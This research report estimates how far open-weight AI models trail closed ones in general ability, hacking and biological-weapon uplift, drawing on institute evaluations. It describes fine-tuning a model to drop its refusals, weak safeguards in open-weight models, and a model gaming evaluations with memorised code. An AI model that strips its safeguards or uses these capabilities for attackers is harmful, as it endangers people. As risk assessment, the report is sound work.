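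The evidence indicates that the lag shrank until January 2025 and has since cycled around roughly half a year. Some public indices suggest that it is still shrinking, but private tests, which are harder to train for, suggest the opposite. The lag also varies by ability. On Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, open-weight models were about seven months behind in September 2026.

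### When similar ability reaches a home computer

Someone who rents chips to run a large open-weight model needs an account with a cloud company, which can close it. To avoid depending on the company, they have to wait for a smaller model that fits on a home computer.

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, the lag was 6 to 12 months for models that could run on a single RTX 5090, which cost about $2,500. This lag is measured from the closed frontier, so it includes the lag of the large open-weight models. If those trailed by about three months, as Epoch AI estimated later in 2025, the models that fit on the card took roughly three to nine months longer.

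Epoch AI's May 2026 scores allow a rough update. Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, is Alibaba's hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model. At four bits per parameter, a model of that size takes up about 17.5 gigabytes, which fits in the RTX 5090's 32 gigabytes of memory. Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 144.9 on the ECI, a level that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had passed in April 2025. The lag was therefore at least ten months, near the upper end of the 2025 range, and compressing the model to four bits would make it perform slightly worse.

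Shrinking a model affects some abilities more than others. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1 with smaller Qwen models trained on its outputs. R1 scored 97% on a mathematics test and 72% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 94% and 62%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 84% and 34%. A single estimate of the consumer delay will therefore be too long for some tasks and too short for others.

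### Why ten times the computing power buys only a few months

Computing power is the main reason for the lag, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs*. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. More computing power lets a developer train bigger models and serve more customers, but most of it goes into experiments to find out what works.

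Lambert is surprised that such a large advantage produces such a small lag. Some arithmetic helps to explain it. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Suppose a leader trains a model with computing power *C*, and a follower has only *C*/*k*. If the follower's supply grows by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years it has (*C*/*k*) × *g*^*t* and needs only *C*/6^*t*. The two are equal when

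*t* = ln(*k*) / ln(6 × *g*).

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a threefold yearly increase in OpenAI's compute spending. If we use that as the growth rate and assume that the follower keeps pace, a tenfold disadvantage makes *t* 0.8 years, or a little under ten months. Doubling the disadvantage to twentyfold adds only about three months, because *t* depends on the logarithm of *k*.

This rough model treats spending as if it were computing power, ignores the months a training run takes, and assumes that the follower already knows the leader's methods. Still, it gives a lag of the right size and shows why the lag can stay fairly steady while budgets grow rapidly. In the model, the lag depends on the ratio between the budgets, which Epoch AI guesses hasn't changed much.

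Open-weight developers did not always lag because they lacked computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Meta used about 1.8 times as much compute to train Llama 3.1 405B as OpenAI used for GPT-4, yet Meta released its model 16 months later. DeepSeek V3 then scored higher than Llama 3.1 405B on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with about a tenth of the training compute.

The ratio may now be moving in the leaders' favour. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending has been growing fourfold a year. Z.ai's revenue for the whole of 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI. It can raise far more than it earns, though, as investors valued the company at $65 billion by July 2026. American export controls also limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, and China's own chip production lags. Z.ai's chief executive, Tang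 Jie, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

Chinese companies can get around part of this by renting chips abroad or smuggling them, and domestic production may eventually catch up. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years but is less sure about later years. The leaders can also run more copies of the best models to speed up their own research, which could lengthen the lag even if the ratio of computing power stayed at ten.

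### Published methods and talent

A follower benefits from the sixfold yearly saving only if it learns the methods that produce it. It can read papers, hire people from the leading companies, or reconstruct a method from hints. Knowing that something is possible also helps, because the follower can commit people and chips to it without fearing a dead end. After OpenAI showed the first reasoning model, several developers built their own within months, some with several times less training compute. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure program, within seven months, even though little about it was public.

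Copying takes time, however. In Epoch AI's example, a developer that understood a new closed model on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own, while the leader kept advancing. Followers also still have to work out much for themselves. MiniMax and Z.ai, for example, use far more computing power for experiments than for final training runs.

The leading companies also copy from open-weight developers, who make this easy by publishing their work. Lambert thinks China has an advantage because its companies build openly on each other's ideas, which could help a breakthrough spread among them faster. The lag should grow if the leading companies reveal less about their methods. A breakthrough that many developers can reproduce would widen the lag at first and then let it shrink again, as it did with R1.

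The closed companies probably have an advantage in talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and Epoch AI finds that pay still differs roughly twofold after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there. But researchers who change jobs carry knowledge in both directions, so the effect on the lag is hard to estimate.

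### Post-training

All of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 came from post-training. Post-training now consists largely of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards successful attempts. This works best where a computer can check the result. Lambert expects open-weight models to stay close behind closed ones in programming for that reason, and because they can learn from so much public code.

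Other work is harder to check automatically, so the customer feedback that large closed companies collect matters more there. Post-training should keep the lag short for tasks with clear answers and may lengthen it for the rest. Post-training at scale also takes a lot of computing power, so as it grows, the leaders' larger budgets could become a bigger advantage.

### The dispute over distillation

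Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, gives followers a shortcut that leaders can't use in the same way. Epoch AI considers this the most convincing explanation of how companies with little computing power stay close to the leaders.

The evidence on how much computing power distillation saves is patchy. In the experiment with R1 and Qwen, distillation reduced the computing power needed severalfold on science questions and by several orders of magnitude on mathematics, but broader comparisons suggest smaller reductions. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as much data. Distillation was only one part of the process, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction. Epoch AI concludes that distillation may reduce the computing power a developer needs severalfold,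 but probably not tenfold.

In the model above, a threefold saving would reduce the disadvantage from tenfold to about 3.3-fold and the lag from a little under ten months to five. Distillation would therefore have a large effect on the lag, but only if the threefold figure is roughly right and followers distil on that scale.

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, which means training their own models on its answers. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), according to Epoch AI. About 4 billion are enough to distil R1. In September 2026, The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms…* reported that three American security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

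Reuters found disagreement about how much distillation helped the companies accused of it. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals…* (November 2026), an unnamed American official said that Washington regards distillation as the main reason the Chinese companies have caught up as far as they have. Two people who know the Chinese developers described it as one of several reasons.

Lambert accepts that constant distillation from the best available closed models probably explains much of how open models have caught up. But he thinks distillation matters less as developers use more reinforcement learning, because a model then learns more from its own attempts than from a teacher's answers. Epoch AI adds that a developer still has to build the practice tasks and run this training itself.

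The public evidence doesn't establish that distillation is the main cause. Epoch AI's estimates are consistent with it being a major one, but they come from a few models and mix savings in data with savings in model size. The official may have seen intelligence that outsiders haven't, but Reuters' account includes no measurement of distillation's effect. Distillation also can't explain the lag's sharp swings by itself, since the shift to reasoning models drove both the widening in late 2024 and the narrowing that followed.

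Distillation's effect on the future lag depends partly on the closed companies. The lag should grow if they keep their strongest models from the public, because followers can't distil models without access to them, or if they succeed in limiting distillation. If Lambert is right about reinforcement learning, both measures will have less effect than they would have had in 2024.

### Who chooses to publish

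The lag also depends on business decisions, because a company can catch up with the frontier and still not release its weights. These decisions can change quickly. In July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in favour of open models. By April 2026, Meta had released Muse Spark as a closed model, though it reportedly planned to offer open versions of its next generation eventually. Baidu moved in the opposite direction with ERNIE 4.5, giving up its commitment to closed models and citing DeepSeek as a reason.

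Alibaba, long a leading publisher of open-weight models, has moved towards closed releases. In November 2026, Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* reported the launch of Qwen4-Max, which Alibaba presented as a rival to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Alibaba did not release the model's weights. If Qwen4-Max is as good as Alibaba says, the gap between American and Chinese developers is smaller than the lag between closed and open-weight models.

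Raschka's figures show how much the lag depends on a few companies' decisions to publish weights. On 3 December 2026 the lag was 93 days because Moonshot had published Kimi K3.1 Pro. If only American companies had published weights, the best available model would have been Amazon Ergo, and the lag would have been 177 days. Decisions made in Beijing therefore shortened the lag by nearly three months, about as much as doubling the leaders' advantage in computing power would lengthen it in the model above. A company that has kept a strong model closed can also publish its weights at any time, which could shorten the lag overnight.

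## How far behind are open models in hacking?

In most tests from 2026, the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. These figures combine skills that open-weight models gain at different speeds. In published tests, an open-weight model took over a whole simulated company network about a month before one gained full control of a browser's JavaScript engine.

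### What the tests measure

Short tasks each test one skill, such as breaking a weak cipher or working out what a program does without its source code. Many are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a model proves that it has broken into a system by retrieving text hidden there. AISI grades its tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. Of the 70 it used to compare open-weight and closed models, 18 suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and eight usually require more than ten years in the field.

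In exploit tests, the model gets a known flaw and must build a working attack. ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each one, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the official fix, which shows where the flaw was. The model earns credit for up to 16 abilities, from making V8 crash to making it run any code the attacker chooses (arbitrary code execution). The score is the share of available credit earned, so a model can score 30% without completing an attack.

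Cyber ranges test whether a model can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold inside and must complete 32 steps to take over the whole network. AISI estimates this would take a human expert 20 hours. The range is easier to attack than a well-defended company's network because nobody is watching for intruders and setting off alarms carries no penalty.

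### The first public estimates

AISI published its first estimate of the lag in July 2026. It gave each model five attempts at each short task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI then ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier in hacking, so its lag on the range was at least seven months. AISI has fewer ranges than short tasks and treats the range results as weaker evidence. It also thinks it slightly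 underestimated the open-weight models, because it did not adapt its setup to get the most out of them.

CAISI used different tests and also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, a lag of about four months. But GLM-5.2 scored far below Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had both come out in April. On ExploitBench, CAISI measured 21% for GLM-5.2, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. On CTF-Archive, a collection of difficult capture-the-flag puzzles, GLM-5.2 solved 39%, GPT-5.5 71% and Mythos Preview 66%. AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that these two closed models had made.

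Lyptus Research had already estimated that GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, lagged by 5.7 months. Like METR, Lyptus measured the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It used 291 tasks, and ten professionals helped estimate how long each would take a person, according to an account of *Import AI 452*, Jack Clark's newsletter. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the results, puts the task length at just over three hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6. This length has doubled every 5.7 months for recent models, which suggests that GLM-5 could handle tasks about half as long as those the best closed models of its day could handle.

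*Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, written in spring 2026, reports that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.1 beat Opus 4.6, then only a few months old, on a private hacking test. The models had to find and exploit flaws that the testers had discovered themselves, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. This is closer to real hacking than most benchmarks, but outsiders cannot check the test, and neither AISI nor CAISI found GLM-5.1's successor ahead of Opus 4.6 two months later. The result shows that an open-weight model can lead on particular tasks, but it is weak evidence about the general lag in hacking.

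### Kimi K3 finishes the range but not the exploits

AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July, shortly before Moonshot released the weights. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The leading American models averaged 76%, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*.

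The difference was clearest in arbitrary code execution, the top of the scale. The best closed models achieved it on 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities on average, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. Kimi K3's improvement over GLM-5.2 therefore came entirely from partial attacks.

Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones, reaching step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best closed models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

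Mythos Preview was the first model, open or closed, to finish the range. In AISI's tests, it completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights 111 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the lag for a first complete attack was under four months. But Kimi K3 was less reliable than Mythos Preview, and by July the best closed models were succeeding in six or seven of ten attempts.

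### GLM-5.3 learns to build exploits

A month later, Z.ai closed much of the gap in exploits with GLM-5.3. Axios reported that the company had let the model practise security tasks in controlled environments. According to Z.ai's figures, reported by Baptista and Chen for Reuters, GLM-5.3 roughly matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on CyberGym (84.5% against 83.8%) but scored well below it on ExploitBench (54.4% against 78.0%).

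CyberGym tests how well models can find known vulnerabilities, usually by producing an input that crashes the program. Most crashes are of little use to an attacker. In an article on *GLM-5.3*, the technology company noze points out that CyberGym's search for new flaws produced 759 crashes, from which manual checks confirmed nine previously unknown vulnerabilities. Two models can therefore tie on CyberGym and still differ greatly in how much damage they could do.

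Japan's AI Safety Institute checked the ExploitBench result in October, but its first attempt went wrong. GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 points out of 16, less than GLM-5.2's 2.80, and according to the logs it had submitted nothing for marking on 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute then changed three settings for how the test software handled the model's reasoning between turns, and GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34 points, or 52%. GLM-5.2's rose only to 3.37. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超…* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes both rounds and gives a score of 5.22 points for Claude Opus 4.8. It also reports a score of about 9.8 from CAISI, which took the best of three attempts, while the Japanese institute allowed one.

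On the corrected test, GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution on seven vulnerabilities. In May, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had done so on 21 and that no other model had done so on any under the same conditions. GLM-5.3's weights came out at the end of August, so the lag for this ability was just under five months. GLM-5.3's average score of 52% is close to the 57% CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, but Mythos Preview completed three times as many attacks, partly because Anthropic's count combined two versions of the test and so included more tries.

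The Japanese institute cautioned that the test runs V8 on its own. In a real browser, other protections separate V8 from the rest of the computer, so an attacker who controls V8 does not necessarily control the machine. The vulnerabilities were also public, and GLM-5.3 may have been trained on analyses of them.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded from Anthropic's own tests, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits without help. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

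The gap was wider in longer attacks. The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen scenarios based on real incidents, in which it had to choose a line of attack, coordinate steps that depended on each other, and recover from failures. It completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in those three, GLM-5.3 moved from one compromised application to other machines on the network and wrote and repaired its own tools to extract the target data. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical assessment.

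### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the current lag

In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described Kimi K3.1 Pro as the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on three of AISI's new ranges, which have stronger security measures than the old ones. Neither model completed the hardest range. Mythos 5 was released in June and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, a lag of between four and five months. AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held since July, while the models anyone can download had become more capable.

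The main estimates for 2026 are close together, given how different the tests are:

| Open-weight model | Tester and test | Matching closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | Lyptus Research, 291 tasks | Not given | 5.7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
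| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, combined hacking tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, hacking assessment | Not given | about 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI, Cyber ECI | Not given | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI, three new ranges | Claude Mythos 5 | 4–5 months |

CAISI's and Epoch AI's estimates of how far GLM-5.3 lags in hacking may differ only because they count back from different dates. On 17 September, CAISI put the model about four months behind. Epoch AI put it six to seven months behind, using a version of its capabilities index that covers only hacking, which Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* introduced on 16 October. A week later, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, explained the result as a match with the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". Counting back from mid-October gives mid-March to mid-April, a period that includes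 the release of Mythos Preview on 7 April. By mid-October, GLM-5.3's weights had been available for about seven weeks. If Epoch AI counted back from October, the lag at release was around five months, and the two estimates nearly agree. If it counted back from the release, they differ by two to three months.

Five months is a reasonable central estimate for the lag at release. It fits the results for Kimi K3.1 Pro and for GLM-5.3's first complete exploits, and it falls within AISI's range. Cautious defenders should plan for a shorter lag, because Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones with a lag of 111 days.

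### Why full attacks give a longer lag

GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short tasks and nearly seven on the range. Part of the reason is that small differences in reliability multiply over a long attack. Suppose a model has probability *p* of completing each step and cannot try again. Its chance of completing *n* steps in a row is

*p*^*n*.

In a 32-step attack, a model that succeeds at each step 98% of the time finishes 52% of its attacks, while one that succeeds 95% of the time finishes 19%. The two models would score nearly the same on a test of short tasks, even though the first completes almost three times as many attacks. An open-weight model might need a few more months of progress to get from 95% to 98%.

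Real models can retry, so their success depends a lot on whether they notice a failure and remember what they have already tried. GLM-5.2 was poor at this. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* places its overall ability near that of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 but notes that it was less reliable, often completing the first stages of an attack but never finishing one. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found Kimi K3 much better at keeping track of a long attack and recovering from setbacks. But on a second set of tests, which ask for original vulnerability research, Kimi K3 had no confirmed success either.

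AISI points out that the number of steps a model completes does not explain why it stopped. The model may lack the skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of its plan. These problems need different fixes, and a fix for losing track of plans would probably also help with ordinary office work and programming. An open-weight model could therefore catch up quickly at full attacks without any special training in hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro may be an example, since it was only four to five months behind on the new ranges.

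The lag that matters depends on the attacker. An experienced criminal can plan the attack and give the model one piece at a time, so what matters is the shorter lag on short tasks. People without those skills need a model that can carry out the whole attack, so they will probably have to wait longer, but there are many more of them.

### Why hacking can be ahead of or behind general ability

CAISI put GLM-5.2 about six months behind in general ability but only four in hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro was further behind in hacking, trailing by 64 days on Raschka's general index and by four to five months on AISI's cyber ranges. So a short lag in general ability doesn't guarantee a short lag in hacking.

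Hacking suits reinforcement learning because a computer can check whether an exploit works. Z.ai's gains with GLM-5.3 came from this kind of training, without a new base model.

Developers also choose how much to train their models for hacking. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in general ability when its weights came out, which is how long GPT-5.5 had been available. But Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, well below the 41% CAISI measured for GPT-5.5. A month later, the smaller GLM-5.3 scored far higher than Kimi K3 on the same test. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which may help explain why that model trails further in hacking than in general ability.

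The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation, or training on another model's outputs, as another reason for Kimi K3's weakness. Other developers had few exploits from closed models to copy, because Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and filters on the public models block much exploit writing. GLM-5.3's performance suggests the resulting delay is short once a developer has its own practice tasks, but nobody outside Z.ai knows how much the model relied on distillation.

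CAISI and AISI also tested Mythos Preview, which the general indices leave out. They can therefore record an earlier date for when closed models first showed a new hacking ability, which makes the measured lag longer.

### How far to trust the scores

The Japanese institute's first result is a reason to treat open-weight scores in general with caution. If the institute had published 0.61 points without reading the logs, GLM-5.3 would have looked weaker than its predecessor. Such mistakes, like badly configured hosting services, mainly affect open-weight scores, so they lengthen the measured lag. The institute also noted that attackers can change the tools and instructions until something works, so a model that fails in one setup may still have the ability.

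A larger token budget can have as much effect as months of progress. When Lyptus reran GPT-5.3 Codex's failed tasks with up to 10 million tokens each, the length of task the model could complete half the time rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. Some of that gain came from having a second try at each failed task. At one doubling every 5.7 months, an improvement of that size would normally take about ten months. A lag is therefore meaningful only if both models had similar token budgets.

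Memorisation can also inflate scores. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that its researchers had planted in open-source code, then reviewed the successful runs. In about 80% of them, the model had used code it memorised in training, which could reveal what the researchers had changed. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, but the effect may still favour later models, because more public material about an old vulnerability is available by the time they are trained. In that case, the true lag is somewhat longer than the measured one.

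Some evaluators have a stake in the outcome. Z.ai was advertising its model, but the Japanese institute got almost the same ExploitBench score, 8.34 points against Z.ai's 8.70. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has defended its decision to restrict Mythos, so evidence that a freely downloadable model is dangerous supports its case. But a near-tie also makes Anthropic's own strongest hacking model look less impressive, so it is unclear which way any bias would run. CAISI is part of the US government, which sees China as a rival in AI. Its estimates deserve more weight where other evaluators agree, as AISI did on GLM-5.2's short-task lag.

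Government testers switch off the closed models' external filters to measure their full ability, but the public gets the filtered versions. The open-weight models' own safeguards did little to prevent hacking in these evaluations. An open-weight model that trails by five months in tests may therefore already be more useful to a criminal than the best closed model on sale.

### What an attack attempt costs

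Open-weight models are also cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosting companies, so actual costs may differ.

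Although GLM-5.3 used more tokens than its rivals in the Japanese test, it cost an average of only $3.70 to reach the first level of an attack on V8, about half as much as Opus 4.8. All 41 tasks cost $679 in total and took 74 hours. Attacking a complete browser cost more. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports spending about $1,000 on computing power for each working attack on Firefox.

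Low prices partly make up for low reliability, because an attacker can keep trying. If Kimi K3 completes The Last Ones one time in ten, ten independent runs give it a 65% chance of at least one success. Ten runs would cost $460 at GLM-5.2's price, though Kimi K3 is a larger model and probably costs more. This calculation works only where failed runs have no consequences, as on the range. On a real network, each one gives the defenders a chance to notice the intruder.

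## What does the lag mean for biological weapons?

Public tests don't support as good an estimate of the lag for biological weapons as they do for hacking, where the estimate is four to seven months. Testers can run a whole hacking attack and check whether it worked, but nobody can safely do the equivalent in biology. Biology testers instead ask models exam questions, count refusals or have experts grade written plans, and they keep some of the most revealing tests private.

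In its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI measured the model's hacking ability closely enough to match it with a closed model from February. In biology, it measured only how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, without checking whether the answers were right.

### What testers have found in open-weight models

OpenAI carried out a worst-case study before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain the model but not build one like it from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without harming its general ability. Then they gave it a web browser and trained it on biology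 tasks.

They compared the retrained model with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the two scored about the same on average. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so the lag on SecureBio's tests was roughly four months, if no earlier closed model had scored as high.

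Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss added little to the risk from open-weight models already available. They had not retrained those other models the way they retrained gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated how dangerous an attacker could make them. That strengthens their conclusion, but it also means that open-weight models as a group were probably more capable than the study measured.

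Some tests were already too easy to distinguish the models. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. Models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. Scores this close are of little use for estimating how many months separate the models.

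SaferAI, another non-profit, evaluated GLM-5.2 in 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the model was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. This is the closest thing to a recent lag estimate for biology, but it is not exact and does not give separate figures for the two fields. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks with possible harmful uses. CAISI found that it answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

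The widest comparison of newer models comes from Reflection, an AI company that released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection ran Beam and twelve other open-weight models on written questions from SecureBio:

| Test | Human expert reference | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33% | Kimi K3, 59.3% |
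| Advanced biological research problems | 14% | Kimi K3, 47.9% |
| Practical virology | 21.1% | GLM-5.2, 56.4% |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 31% | Beam, 61% |

All 13 models beat the expert reference on the pathogen test, and the top five were within one point of each other. Reflection included no closed models, so its results don't measure how far open models lag closed ones. The results suggest that progress in hacking doesn't automatically bring progress in biology, since Kimi K3 and its predecessor, Kimi K2.6, both scored 50.5% on practical virology.

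Exam scores may also be a poor measure of what a person can do with a model. Reflection gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and an expert graded the plans. Nine Beam users and eight Kimi K3 users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56 points, about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's combined total.

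Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but the trial was too small to show that. One high scorer among ten people is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to above 40%, and even a low rate could matter if many people tried. The trial also had no group working without AI, so there was no baseline from which to measure help.

Reflection also measured refusals with a benchmark that SecureBio introduced in *BioTIER* (2026). Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk requests, Meta's Muse Glimmer 77.1% and gpt-oss 61.3%. The other ten models, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, each refused at most 35.9%.

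Reflection rated Beam's biological risk as limited because comparable open-weight models were already available. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta similarly judged that releasing one of its own open models was unlikely to add to the risk of a catastrophe. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that small increases in risk can add up to a large one. If each developer compares its model only with the last one released, open-weight models could become dangerous without any single release appearing to add much risk.

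### What the closed developers' thresholds mean

Closed developers test their models more thoroughly and publish whether they judge a model to have crossed certain thresholds. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model with "CB-1" capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model with "CB-2" capabilities could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. OpenAI's "High" level is close to CB-1, since it also concerns helping novices create known biological threats.

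In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, but it was far from the first model to do so. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed an earlier threshold with a similar meaning, according to the company's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology.

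Anthropic judges that no closed model has crossed the higher threshold. In June 2026, it placed Claude Mythos 5 below that threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers with ample resources.

In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the evidence. Teams used the model in research exercises, and graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

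Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, agrees with Anthropic's decision but complains that the company has not made clear what result would have led to the opposite decision. He also doubts that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance. If they didn't, defenders would lose part of their head start before anyone knew it had begun.

### When comparable open-weight models might arrive

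Estimates of the general lag run from about four months to about ten. If biology followed the same pattern, open-weight models would match these closed models at the following times:

| Closed model | Developer's judgement | Date | 4 months later | 10 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out the earlier, lower threshold | May 2025 | September 2025 | March 2026 |
| ChatGPT Agent | Treated as "High" | July 2025 | November 2025 | May 2026 |
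| Claude Mythos 5 | Below CB-2, but less clearly than before | June 2026 | October 2026 | April 2027 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Treated as CB-1 | September 2026 | January 2027 | July 2027 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Below CB-2 | November 2026 | March 2027 | September 2027 |

The best open-weight models have probably reached the lower threshold, the level at which Anthropic and OpenAI began taking extra precautions. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, both after the latest dates in the first two rows. Counting the lag from Opus 5.5 would suggest that open-weight models are still months away from this threshold, but Opus 5.5 was not the first closed model to reach it. For the higher threshold, the lag has not started. An open-weight model would cross it before March 2027 only if the lag were under four months or Anthropic had misjudged Mythos 5.2.

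These dates are rough, mainly because "could not rule out" is a weaker claim than "found". Opus 4 may have given novices no real help towards a weapon, in which case the lag should start later. The categories are also broad. Opus 4 and Opus 5.5 fall on the same side of the higher threshold, although Opus 5.5 is far more capable, so an open-weight model that matches Opus 4 may be much less dangerous than one that matches Opus 5.5. Older and newer judgements are also harder to compare because Anthropic revised its threshold for new weapons during 2026 (Anthropic, *Risk Report*, 2026).

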